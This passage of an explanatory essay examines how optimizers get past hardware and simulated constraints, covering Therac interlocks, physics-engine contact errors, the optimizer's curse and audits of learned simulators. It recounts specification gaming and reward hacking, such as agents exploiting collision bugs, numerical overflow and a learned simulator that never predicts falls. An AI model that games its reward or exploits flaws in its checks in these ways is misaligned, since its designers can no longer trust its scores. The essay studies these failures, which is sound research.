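The interlocks also helped hide the error. Leveson reports that people learned the two machines shared software routines after someone found a bug related to a Therac-25 accident in the Therac-20's program. While the interlocks worked, the error caused no injuries that would have given anyone a reason to look for it. Leveson and Turner criticize the common assumption that reused software is safer because it has already been used extensively. The Therac-20's record reflected the software and the interlocks together, so it provided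 little evidence of how the software would perform without them.

Learned policies could mislead designers in the same way. If a robot arm has always worked beside a steel plate, its clean record doesn't show whether the policy avoids the forbidden zone or constantly pushes against the plate. Removing the plate would reveal which, but it might injure someone. A force sensor on the plate would be a safer way to find out.

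Hardware backups can also lose their independence from software. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. Such a backup is a modelled constraint, like a software joint limit, even if the barrier itself is steel.

### When the optimizer can reach the bolts

People can optimize around hardware too. Suppose a guard on a metal press adds 4 seconds to a 20-second cycle. In an eight-hour shift, an operator can make 1,200 parts with the guard in place and 1,440 without it. If the operator's pay depends on output, the guard reduces their earnings, and removing it may take only a spanner. If the press also has an interlock that lets it run only when a switch detects a closed guard, the operator might wedge the switch so that it always registers the guard as closed.

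The steel didn't fail in either case. The guard would still stop a hand, but someone with a spanner can remove it. The operator is part of a larger process that optimizes for output, and that process can change the hardware. By contrast, Toddler's learning algorithm could change 35 numbers but not the curve of the robot's feet. A different algorithm that also chose the shape of the feet could have optimized that shape too.

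Besides this lack of access, the successful cases all had a requirement that was itself physical, such as the timing of a swinging leg or the delivery of a beam. Designers could therefore build hardware that acted directly on what they cared about. They could not do the same for a requirement like delivering a parcel to the right address, which no shape of leg could make a robot meet.

None of these cases involved a powerful optimizer looking for a way to get past the hardware. The Therac-20's interlocks faced a software fault that appeared only when circumstances triggered it, whereas an optimizer rewarded for getting past an interlock could try thousands of variations and repeat whichever one worked. Current robots add little evidence about such optimizers. Hoffmann and Patni (2025) argue in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* that robots run by large AI models make little use of their bodies,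 since the models often specify only where a gripper should go and whether it should open or close.

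## How do agents exploit simulated physics?

Unlike the Therac-20's interlocks, simulated floors and walls have had to withstand optimizers that search for a way past them. A learning algorithm can try millions of movements in a simulator without breaking anything, and some of the movements it finds score well only because the program computes the physics incorrectly. Many of these exploits begin when two bodies touch, so it helps to know how a simulator handles contact.

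### How a program keeps bodies apart

A rigid-body simulator treats objects as solids that don't deform. It repeats three operations, although engines differ in the order and the details:

1. It advances time by a few milliseconds and moves every body according to its velocity.
2. It compares the bodies' shapes and lists the pairs that overlap or nearly touch, with the depth and direction of each overlap.
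3. It calculates forces or changes in velocity that push the overlapping bodies apart.

A simulated wall may resist an arm only after the arm has entered it, whereas a steel plate resists on contact. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of learned control for robot hands (Abuelsamen, 2026), engines that prevent overlap by correcting velocities leave an overlap of roughly the approach speed times the length of the time step. A finger closing at 0.5 metres per second could sink 2 millimetres into an object during a 4-millisecond step.

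The shapes can also be wrong, because the program may check for contact using simpler shapes than the ones it draws. If it wraps a mug in a convex hull, the tightest surface without hollows, the hull fills the mug's opening and a simulated finger can't reach inside.

### Soft and hard contact

MuJoCo uses soft contacts, which allow some overlap and remove it gradually. MuJoCo's *Computation*, another chapter of its documentation, gives two main reasons. All real materials deform a little, and the standard hard-contact model with friction leads to problems that are NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves all of them quickly. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model* describes a simulator that follows the same convention. If *φ* is the overlap and *φ̇* its rate of change, the program aims for the acceleration

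−*bφ̇* − *kφ*.

The second term pulls the overlap towards zero, and the first damps the motion so that it doesn't overshoot. The user chooses a time constant, which sets *b* and *k*, and the overlap disappears over roughly that time.

NVIDIA's PhysX engine uses hard contacts. It is designed to remove the whole overlap between bodies in a single step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set. Removing a 20-millimetre overlap in 4 milliseconds requires a speed of 5 metres per second. Removing it over 40 milliseconds requires an average of 0.5 metres per second, at which a body has one hundredth of the kinetic energy.

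Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*. They released a simulated can from 300 positions inside a basket, nearly all of them overlapping its walls or floor. Both engines used the same shapes, masses and 4-millisecond step. They counted the can as thrown if it reached at least 1 metre per second and travelled at least 4 centimetres.

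| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed (m/s) | Time to remove overlap (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, as in the robot benchmark | 91% | 8.77 | 2.6 |
| PhysX, separation limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 | 16.5 |
| PhysX, separation limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 | 169 |
| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 | 38.6 |
| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 | 10.6 |

The settings matter at least as much as the choice of engine, since MuJoCo throws many cans when made stiffer and PhysX throws none when slowed. But a soft model lets objects sink into each other. Abuelsamen explains that a loaded contact in such a model comes to rest at a depth equal to the load multiplied by the softness, so a robot that leans harder on a soft wall goes further into it.

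### Skipping a wall

A fast object can pass through a wall between one time step and the next, which is known as tunnelling. A point moving at 2 metres per second travels 8 millimetres in a 4-millisecond step. If it starts the step 1 millimetre in front of a wall 5 millimetres thick, it ends 2 millimetres beyond the wall. A program that checks only these two positions finds no overlap to correct.

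The point skips the wall if it starts a step less than 3 millimetres in front of it. If its distance from the wall is random, this happens on three out of eight approaches. A policy that can shift its starting position by a few millimetres could make the point skip the wall every time.

With 2-millisecond steps, the point moves only 4 millimetres at a time and can't miss the wall, but the simulation needs twice as many steps. Thick objects are also harder to get through the wall. With 4-millisecond steps, a block 30 millimetres deep would have to travel more than 35 millimetres in one step, which takes a speed of over 8.75 metres per second.

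Engines can also prepare for a contact before it happens. PhysX does this once two bodies are within a set distance of each other, and NVIDIA's *Collision Behavior Guide* recommends a setting that increases this distance for fast objects. Even slow objects can pass through thin walls, however. NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Collision* warns that one of PhysX's ways of storing shapes can miss very thin parts if its resolution is too low, so those parts don't collide with anything.

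### Energy from arithmetic

Motion without any contact can go wrong too. The simplest way to advance time is the Euler method, which assumes that velocity and acceleration stay constant during each step. Take a ball on a spring, with position *x*, velocity *v* and angular frequency *ω*. A step of length *h* replaces

*x* with *x* + *hv*, and *v* with *v* − *hω*²*x*.

The ball's energy is proportional to *v*² + *ω*²*x*² and should stay constant. If we substitute the new values, the cross terms cancel and the energy is 1 + *h*²*ω*² times what it was before.

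With 4-millisecond steps, a ball that oscillates once every two seconds gains about 4% in energy over one second. A ball that oscillates five times per second gains 1.6% at every step, so its energy grows about 50-fold in the same time. The error therefore adds energy faster to small, rapid movements.

In the early 1990s, the computer artist Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, along with the networks that controlled them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) reports that his simulator at first used the Euler method, and that some creatures swam at unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. The system Sims published in 1994 used a more accurate method, which adjusts the length of each time step based on an estimate of the error.

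### Exploits that begin at a contact

Sims's creatures also exploited an error in the collision code. When he selected them for jumping, some evolved to knock the corners of two of their own body parts together in a way that triggered the error and threw them into the air.

In a later experiment by Cheney and colleagues, which Lehman and colleagues also describe, evolution affected the simulator's time step. The simulator saved computation by using longer steps for soft robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and during the long steps their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, which gave the robots energy that no muscle had supplied, and they vibrated across the ground. To prevent this, the researchers increased the damping at ground contacts, set a minimum robot size and changed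 how the simulator calculated the time step.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated walker that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, traces this to Box2D, a two-dimensional physics engine. One leg had entered the other, and the resulting spurious forces pushed the walker along.

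The clearest case of an optimizer getting past a simulated wall comes from the video game NERO, in which players train robots and put up walls so that the robots learn to go around them. Lehman and colleagues report that, during the game's development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them climb the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the game engine.

### Exploits that need no collision error

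*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes other tricks found by the hide-and-seek agents that learned to run away forever. Hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and seekers learned to use ramps to climb over obstacles. The hiders then used faults in the contact physics to remove the ramps from the play area. The seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them upwards.

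Seekers also learned "box surfing", in which an agent stands on a box, grabs it and rides it to wherever the hiders are. This worked because the simulated agents moved by applying forces directly to themselves, without pushing against anything, so an agent holding a box could accelerate both. A real person standing on a box can't propel it by pushing forwards on it, because the push on the box and the reaction on the person cancel out. Quanta Magazine reported that the researchers had not foreseen box surfing. OpenAI, where the team worked, wrote that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

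Agents can exploit numerical overflow in a simulator. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved programs to slow an aircraft as it landed on a carrier, with a penalty for large forces. Lehman and colleagues recount that evolution produced forces too large for the computer to store, which sometimes rolled over to zero and earned a perfect score. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists a similar overflow in MuJoCo, where an algorithm was meant to maximize the forward speed of a simulated runner.

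Other models lack a physical rule. When William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, and the result of the next search violated a different physical law.

Unlike these cases, Sims's best-known failure did not depend on a flaw in the simulated physics. He rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground, and they grew tall and fell over. A real tower of blocks would fall too. More accurate physics would not have helped, because the creatures broke no physical constraint and still didn't do what Sims wanted. He had to let each creature settle before he began to measure its speed.

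These stories show what optimizers can find, but not how often they find it. Lehman and colleagues chose theirs from 90 submissions because they were striking.

### Robot hands and walking robots

Recent reports suggest that the problem persists in robotics. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on training robot hands in simulation, states that grasping policies often learn to exploit physics that exists only in the simulator, typically unrealistic friction, and then do poorly on real hands.

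Too much friction in a simulator could make objects easier to hold. Two fingers that each press on an object with force *N* can hold up a weight of at most 2*μN*, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction. To hold a 1-newton object, each finger must press with 0.5 newtons if *μ* is 1, and with 1 newton if *μ* is 0.5. A policy that learned the lighter grip in a simulator with too much friction would drop the real object. The researchers trained the hand with its palm facing up and dropped objects into it, which removed the approach phase in which policies could exploit the physics.

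Grasping is especially hard to simulate because it involves many lasting contacts, all close to slipping, on an object much lighter than the hand. Abuelsamen describes a comparison by Erez and colleagues in which different physics engines simulated a hand holding a capsule. The longest time step at which the capsule stayed in the hand differed between engines by a factor of 500.

It is also hard to say how many published grasps depend on such errors, because none of the 113 papers on learned manipulation that Abuelsamen reviewed reports how deep a loaded fingertip sinks into the object it holds. The simulator could provide this depth. NVIDIA already calculates overlap in its own assembly tasks and reduces the reward as the overlap approaches a millimetre.

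*Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) points out that a policy may adapt to a badly modelled object and still complete the task. A high success rate in simulation therefore doesn't show that the physics is accurate. Large collections of simulated cabinets and drawers often leave out mass, friction and damping. If the user accepts default values, such as the same mass for every part and no damping, the joints can swing in ways that real ones don't.

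*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes how small errors in the stiffness, friction or shape of the simulated ground change the forces on a walking robot's feet and the timing of its steps, which can destabilize a gait that worked in simulation. This mismatch is not necessarily an exploit, because a policy exploits an error only if the error raises its score. A robot can fail on real ground because of an error that gave it no advantage in simulation.

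### When the simulator throws the object out

Simulator errors can also lower the score. In one episode that Zhou and colleagues recorded, a simulated robot put a can into a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark counted the episode as a failure.

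The researchers call this a contact artifact: an object starts to move as it touches something, and neither gravity nor a push from the robot can explain the motion. To find such events they built SimuGuard, a program that records every physics step and flags suspicious motion. An object becomes a candidate if it

- touched another body within the previous 40 milliseconds,
- is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, and
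- changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one 4-millisecond step.

Gravity alone changes an object's velocity by only about 0.04 metres per second in that time. The object must then travel at least 4 centimetres within 240 milliseconds, and either fly freely for 16 milliseconds or keep colliding violently with its container.

SimuGuard next filters out events that have ordinary explanations. An object that falls from a height Δ*z* reaches a speed of √(2*g*Δ*z*), so the program keeps an event only if the object's peak speed is more than 1.5 times that. For a can that has dropped 10 centimetres, the threshold is about 2.1 metres per second. The program also discards events in which the robot pushed a container and the object inside moved with it.

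Five robotics engineers checked the results for the can-and-basket task. They judged 37 of 40 flagged clips physically implausible, and they judged none of the 20 deliberately difficult clips without an artifact implausible. The detector was much less reliable on two other benchmarks, where 26% and 30% of the flags that people checked were correct.

A flag doesn't show that the artifact decided the episode, so SimuGuard tests this by rebuilding the scene and repeating every recorded motor command. It has to start from the first step because PhysX doesn't restore a saved state exactly once bodies are touching. In all 96 failures the researchers checked this way, the replay matched the recording bit for bit. Because the replays were exact, the researchers could limit how fast PhysX separated the ejected object, starting 0.1 seconds before the artifact, and know that any difference came from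 that change.

### A gap that counted as an overlap

Zhou and colleagues tested LingBot-VA, a policy that predicts future video along with its actions, on the 50 tasks of the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark. The artifacts were concentrated in five tasks that involve putting objects in baskets or stacking bowls. LingBot-VA failed 44 of its 260 episodes on these tasks, and 40 of those failures contained an artifact, as did 19 of the 216 successes. On the other 45 tasks, only 12 of 146 failures contained one.

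On the can-and-basket task, PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 millimetres when an artifact began. Removing that overlap in one 4-millisecond step implies a speed of about 5.4 metres per second, and the can's velocity changed by 4.36 metres per second. But the can moved less than a millimetre during the step. In the 35 episodes that the researchers traced, the two pieces that supposedly overlapped were a median of 15 millimetres apart when the step began.

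The cause was a fixed threshold. To measure the distance between two shapes, PhysX constructs triangles from pairs of points on them and uses these to home in on the closest points. It rejects a triangle with corners *a*, *b* and *c* as too small or thin to use if

|*ab* × *ac*|² ≤ 2⁻²³,

with lengths in metres. The quantity inside the bars is twice the triangle's area. For a right triangle with two short sides of length *s*, the left-hand side is *s*⁴, so the program rejects the triangle if *s* is below about 1.9 centimetres. Some pieces of the basket wall were no bigger than that. After the rejection, the search could stop at points that were not the closest. PhysX then measured from the wrong face of a piece and reported an overlap equal to the real gap plus the thickness of the piece.

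A later version of PhysX uses a threshold of 2⁻⁴⁶, which lowers the limit on *s* to about 0.35 millimetres. The researchers ran PhysX's contact code on recorded positions, outside the simulator. With the old threshold, the code reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced, but with the new one it produced none and still reported 4 real overlaps at their correct depths.

They then changed this one number in the benchmark's simulator. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on the five tasks, up from 89, and episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to 0. A second policy, HyVLA, improved from 269 to 290 successes out of 300. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's results barely changed, going from 721 to 719 successes out of 780.

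### Unreliable walls without gaming

This is strong evidence that a simulated wall can fail badly, but not that the policies had learned to exploit the flaw. Zhou and colleagues distinguish their study of evaluation from cases in which agents exploit bugs during training. The artifacts mostly hurt policies that had already done the task. On the five tasks, LingBot-VA failed 40 of its 59 episodes with an artifact and 4 of the 201 without one. The benchmark's scripted demonstrations, which involve no learning, had the same problem. On the can-and-basket task, 16 of the 22 failed demonstrations contained an ejection. Training in this simulator would generally favor policies that avoid the flaw.

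The 19 successes with an artifact are harder to interpret. Sixteen came from the can-and-basket task, where a can that flies up may land back in the basket. When the researchers replayed the flagged episodes with slower separation, 21 of the 40 failures became successes and 10 of the 19 successes became failures, which raised the overall success rate from 83.1% to 87.3%. The 10 new failures don't prove that the artifact had helped, because a replay repeats whatever the policy did after the can flew off, and those actions may be wrong for a can that stayed where it was.

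The smaller threshold also removes only one cause of violent separation. In another test, a heavy simulated cube landed on a light one and sank 32 millimetres into it. PhysX threw the light cube out at 63 metres per second, and the smaller threshold made no difference because the cubes really did overlap. O3DE's *PhysX Best Practices*, written for game developers, warns that objects intersecting the terrain may "rocket into space".

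In the RoboLab benchmark, Zhou and colleagues found that objects sometimes stuck to a gripper after it had opened. This error looks more useful to a policy, because an optimizer could exploit it to carry objects without grasping them. SimuGuard flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes for this error, and in 10 of the 20 clips the researchers checked, the object did stick to the gripper or pass through it. But the flagged episodes succeeded less often than the rest. Excluding them slightly raised the success rates of the two tested policies, from 28.1% to 29.2% and from 8.8% to 9.1%.

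## Why does optimization find the errors in a model?

A simulator's errors can lower a policy's score, as when a can flew out of its basket after being placed correctly, or raise it, as when NERO's robots wiggled up walls. Optimization selects policies with high scores, so it favors those that benefit from the errors.

A model can allow behaviours that are impossible in reality, such as climbing a smooth vertical wall. If these behaviours score well, the optimizer tends to find them, and they become simulator exploits. A model can also rule out behaviours that are possible in reality. For example, if a convex hull fills the opening of a simulated mug, a search will never find a grip that hooks over the rim.

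Designers usually discover an exploit when they try it on a real robot. A missing behaviour is harder to notice, because the policy the search finds may work, but less well than the one it could not try. A missing behaviour can also be dangerous, because if the model leaves out how a real arm bends under load, the designer may wrongly conclude that the arm can't reach the technician.

Most errors are smaller ones, where both the model and reality allow the behaviour but the model scores it slightly wrong. Even if these scores are too low as often as too high, the policy with the best score is likely to be one that the model overrates.

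### The best score is usually too good

Suppose two policies are both worth exactly 0, and a model independently scores each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each score is right on average, but the higher of the two is +1 unless both are −1, so it is +1 three quarters of the time and averages 0.5. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler call this effect the optimizer's curse, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a similar example of theirs.

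The effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose every policy has a true value of 0, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best of *K* scores is below *v* only if all *K* scores are, which has probability *F*(*v*)ᴷ, where *F*(*v*) is the probability that a single score is below *v*. About 98% of single scores are below 2, but the chance that 100 scores all are is only about 10%. The best score averages about 1.5 among 10 policies, 2.5 among 100 and 3.2 among 1,000, even though the chosen policy's true value is always 0.

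The growth is slow, since even a million policies would bring the average to only about 4.9. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves an upper limit, which is √(2 log *K*) for a single round of scores like these, or about 3.7 for 1,000 policies. The paper also shows that averaging more independent observations shrinks the bias. With 100 observations per policy, the errors and the bias would both be a tenth as large. But running one simulator 100 times doesn't provide 100 independent observations of its physics, because if the friction is wrong, it is wrong in every run.

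Real differences between policies reduce the bias, because a clearly better policy can be chosen without a lucky error. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) shows this for three options whose true values are spaced Δ apart. With errors of standard deviation 1, the average overestimate falls from 0.85 when Δ is 0 to 0.54 when Δ is 1 and 0.21 when Δ is 2. This reduction shrinks as an optimizer improves, because late in training it compares policies that are all about equally good, and the errors determine which one it picks.

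Errors also differ in size, and the search tends to select policies that the model predicts badly. Suppose 990 policies have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and another 10 have errors with a standard deviation of 3. The best score averages about 3.2 in the large group and 4.6 in the small one, so the winner usually comes from the 1% of policies for which the model is least reliable. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) proves that choosing the largest estimate can be arbitrarily worse than the best possible rule, even if the chooser first subtracts a fixed multiple of each estimate's uncertainty.

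### Why the bias is never negative

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define this effect for robots that learn in simulation. They treat the physical parameters *ξ* of a simulator, such as masses and friction coefficients, as random, because nobody knows the true ones. *J*(*θ*, *ξ*) is the value of policy *θ* in the simulator with parameters *ξ*, and *Ĵ*ₙ(*θ*) is the policy's average value over *n* simulators drawn at random. The simulation optimization bias is

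*b* = E[max *Ĵ*ₙ(*θ*)] − max E[*J*(*θ*, *ξ*)],

where both maxima are over all policies and E is the average over possible draws. The first term is the best score the designer can expect to see in training. The second is the best average value that any policy can really achieve.

Jensen's inequality states that E[*f*(*X*)] ≥ *f*(E[*X*]) for any convex function *f*. Taking the maximum of a list is convex, because the maximum of an average can't exceed the average of the maxima. For example, the lists (1, −1) and (−1, 1) each have a maximum of 1, but their average is (0, 0), with a maximum of 0. Applied to the policies' scores, the inequality gives

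E[max *Ĵ*ₙ(*θ*)] ≥ max E[*Ĵ*ₙ(*θ*)].

If the errors are unbiased, each policy's average score E[*Ĵ*ₙ(*θ*)] equals its true average value E[*J*(*θ*, *ξ*)]. The right-hand side is then the second term of the definition, so *b* cannot be negative. It is zero only if the same policy ranks first, or ties for first, in every draw.

The designer's disappointment can be larger than *b*, because the chosen policy may be worse than the best one available. The disappointment is then *b* plus the difference in true value between the two policies.

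Muratore and his co-authors illustrate the bias with a person in a catapult, on either Mars or Venus, who wants the lowest possible flight and can adjust only the spring. When the planet was drawn at random 30 times, the lowest average height for that sample was about 0.9 metres below what any setting could achieve in the long run. They prove that the best training score falls, on average, as the number of sampled simulators grows, which is one argument for domain randomization. They also trained policies in only one simulator and tested them on two real balancing machines. The policies had solved the task in simulation but failed in all but two trials with a ball on a plate and in every trial with a pole on a cart.

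The definition assumes that reality is one more draw from the same distribution as the simulators. If every simulator leaves out the same effect, drawing more of them doesn't help. Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, note that policies transfer even less well when the model omits physical phenomena.

### Shared errors and gradients

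An error that affects every policy equally doesn't change which one ranks highest. If a simulator adds 1 point to every score, the designer still picks the right policy but overestimates its score. In the normal example, a correlation of *ρ* between every pair of errors multiplies the bias by √(1 − *ρ*), so a correlation of 0.75 reduces the average bias for the best of 1,000 policies from about 3.2 to 1.6.

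The model's errors on similar policies are usually correlated, because two nearly identical gaits touch the ground in nearly the same way. A thousand slight variations of one gait therefore offer far fewer chances of an error that happens to raise the score than a thousand unrelated gaits. But the correlation also makes such an error easier for an optimizer to follow, because if a small change to the policy raises the score slightly through an error, a further change in the same direction will probably raise it again.

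Many learning algorithms follow such slopes directly by estimating the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, and moving the policy that way. Suppose a policy has 35 adjustable numbers *x*ᵢ, and its true value is minus the sum of their squares, so the best policy has every number at 0. For each number, the model wrongly adds either *x*ᵢ or −*x*ᵢ to the score, with equal probability. Averaged over these random errors, every policy's score is right. But a gradient search that starts at the best policy will leave it and stop where every number is ½ or −½, whichever gives the higher score. There the modelled score is 8.75 and the true value is −8.75. Guessing at random among the policies with every number at ½ or −½ would find this one about once in 34 billion tries.

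Some methods compute gradients through the model. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of learned simulators, these methods are efficient but more vulnerable to the model's errors.

Gradient-based planning doesn't always exploit a model's errors, however. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a gradient-based planner whose predicted and actual returns differed little on a simulated pendulum task, the only task for which it reports this comparison. The paper attributes this to the planner looking only a short way ahead and replanning at every step, which gives errors little time to build up.

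### A learned simulator without falls

Engineers can also replace a simulator's equations with a neural network that learns from recordings to predict a robot's next state. Each prediction becomes input for the next, so errors can accumulate. *WoVR* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a video-generating model, warns that long chains of predictions can end in apparent successes that would be failures in reality. If the learning algorithm rewards these false successes, it will train the policy to produce more of them.

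*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) is the most detailed study of this problem. It examines the Robotic World Model, a published learned simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorized joints. The network predicts 45 numbers, including the body's velocity and the angle of every joint, 50 times per simulated second. Policies train on sequences of 100 predictions, or two simulated seconds.

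The simulator's developers had released one trained model and a 200-second recording of the robot walking. The robot never falls in the recording's 10,000 rows. Singh rebuilt the simulator, trained it on most of this recording, and trained policies inside three of the rebuilt versions. Singh also built a model of the robot in MuJoCo to test the policies under ordinary physics. The developers' own walking policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes there.

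The new policies fell in all 80 episodes, although they had fallen in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes inside the learned simulators. Even when Singh gave the simulators the true events leading up to a real fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. A separate part of the network was meant to predict falls, but it had no examples of falls to learn from.

This omission made the feasible set wrong in both directions. The robot could fall in MuJoCo but almost never in the learned simulators, which therefore also allowed it to continue after movements that should have ended in a fall.

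Singh describes the result as model exploitation, and two other measurements support this. The failing policies earned predicted rewards between 3.8 and 5.1, compared with 2.1 for a policy trained in the released model, which fell in only 10% of episodes. They also reached states 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as the developers' policy did. But exploitation may not be the whole explanation, because only 12.8% of the speeds and turning rates that Singh asked for in training were close to any in the recording. The simulators would therefore have predicted badly for much of the training anyway.

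### Better predictions, worse walking

More data improved the predictions but not the policies. Singh generated 6 million new transitions in MuJoCo, including noisy and random movements, and trained simulators on them from scratch. The best simulator predicted the MuJoCo robot more accurately than the released model did at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. Yet when Singh ran the developers' policy inside it, the simulated robot fell in 39% of episodes, compared with none in the released model. Singh later found design mistakes in how these simulators weighted the 45 numbers and how long they were trained, so the results are weak evidence about what more data could achieve.

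The next experiment avoided those mistakes by starting from the released model. Singh trained copies of it a little further on MuJoCo data and tested 18 of them, each with two or three new policies. Each policy received a walking score between 0 and 1 for how closely the robot followed the requested speed and turning rate, with 0 for every moment after a fall. The developers' policy scored 0.94, standing still scored 0.07, and the two policies from the unmodified model scored 0.61 and 0.57. A copy failed if most of its policies scored below 0.15.

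All 18 copies predicted the MuJoCo robot better than the released model did, both 1 and 8 steps ahead, but 13 of them failed. At the original learning rate, 20 further training steps were enough to cause failure. The three copies with the lowest error 1 step ahead all failed, as did the three with the lowest error 8 steps ahead.

At 100 steps, the length used in policy training, only 2 of the 18 copies predicted better than the released model. The further training may therefore have improved the short predictions while damaging the long ones that policies depend on. Singh had already found such a reversal in a simulator trained to predict one step from true recorded states. Compared with a simulator trained on its own predictions, it was slightly better one step ahead, but its error was twice as large at 100 steps and five times as large at 368. However, error at 100 steps did not clearly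 predict which copies would fail either. Its rank correlation with walking was 0.16 (95% interval −0.34 to 0.65).

The most accurate ranking of the copies came from running the developers' policy inside each one and measuring how well it walked and how uncertain the simulator's predictions were. These two measures had rank correlations of about 0.8 with the walking scores of the new policies. The measures may reflect only how far each copy had moved from the released model, and the test also requires a policy that already works.

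The study used no hardware and covered one robot with one gait on flat ground. The recording came from another simulator, and Singh's own physics model served as the standard. The policies had little training, and even the best policy from the nine simulators in Singh's first comparison fell in about a third of episodes. All 18 copies were made from one released model whose training data are unknown. The audit therefore shows that better short-range prediction can occur alongside worse policies, but not how often this happens.

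### An uncertainty estimate on the wrong scale

One defence is to keep the policy away from states where the model is unreliable. The released model makes five predictions at each step, and policy training subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to how much the predictions differ.

This spread ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error at 100 steps ahead. But it was far too small. If it were a correct standard deviation for normally distributed errors, about 68% of outcomes would fall within one spread of the prediction, but only 4.6% did. Covering 68% would have required multiplying the spread by 6.6 at one step ahead, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368. The released model may have been trained on the recording Singh used for these measurements, so the figures for new data could be worse.

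A designer could correct for a constant factor by increasing the penalty's weight, but no single weight can correct for a factor that grows with the number of steps. A weight that is right one step ahead is almost five times too small 100 steps ahead, where errors have had the most time to accumulate.

Part of the cause is that the five predictions come from networks that share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Each network also estimates its own standard deviation *σ*, but the training formula makes this useless. If the network predicts *μ* and the true value is *y*, the expected loss is

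(*μ* − *y*)² + *σ*²,

which is lowest when *σ* is zero, however uncertain the prediction is. The released code never uses this second estimate.

The penalty can also be too strong. In one simulator that Singh trained from scratch, the five predictions differed more from each other, so the usual weight made the penalty larger than any reward for walking. The policy learned to end each episode immediately. Over 2,000 updates, the average episode shrank from 228 steps to 1.

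### What average accuracy measures

Suppose a model scores 999 of 1,000 policies correctly and overrates the other by 5 points. Its average error is 0.005 points. If the policies' true values are all less than 5 points apart, the optimizer will choose the overrated policy, even if it is the worst.

Average accuracy measures how well a model predicts behaviour like that in the test data, which is enough to reject some bad models. When Singh added eight compressed copies of the released model to the comparison, most of them with large errors and failing policies, error at 100 steps helped to predict walking (a rank correlation of 0.47, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.78). But an optimizer chooses its behaviour after the test, using the model's own scores, and the test data may contain nothing similar to what it chooses.

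A limit on the worst error gives a stronger guarantee. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* assumes rewards between 0 and 1 per step and defines *δ* as the largest error, over all states and actions, in the model's probabilities for what happens next. Suppose later rewards count for less, so that the policy in effect plans *H* steps ahead. If one policy then scores higher than another in the model by more than about *H*²*δ*, the other can't score higher in reality by more than about *H*²*δ*. When *δ* is 0.001, this threshold is 0.1 points out of 10 for *H* = 10, but 10 points out of 100 for *H* = 100. Designers rarely know *δ*, because measuring it would mean testing every action in every state, including those that no recording contains.

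Designers can more easily test the policy that the optimizer has chosen. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of learning in robots, recommends an independent physical evaluation because predicted reward alone isn't enough to judge a policy. Repeating the test in the same simulator would repeat the errors that led the optimizer to choose the policy. A fair trial on the real robot gives an unbiased estimate for a single policy, but if the designer tries ten policies and keeps the one with the best result, selection biases that result again, this time through errors in the physical measurement.

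## What happens when optimization runs on real physics?

An optimizer that tests every candidate on real hardware has no simulator errors to exploit. The best-known experiments of this kind come from evolvable hardware, in which an evolutionary algorithm rewires an electronic circuit and keeps the versions that perform best.

### A tone detector without a clock

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a search for a circuit that could tell two tones apart. The input was either a 1 or 10 kilohertz square wave, a voltage that jumps back and forth between two levels. Thompson wanted the output to stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other.

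The circuit had to fit into one corner of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a computer can rewire by writing to its memory. Thompson used 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells. Each cell could exchange signals with its four neighbours and perform a simple logical operation, such as AND. Eighteen bits set the operation and connections of each cell, so 1,800 bits described a whole circuit.

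An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock or with capacitors outside the chip, but Thompson allowed neither. A 1-kilohertz wave repeats every millisecond, whereas a signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds. Even a signal passing through all 100 cells in turn would take less than half a microsecond, and many people thought the task was impossible.

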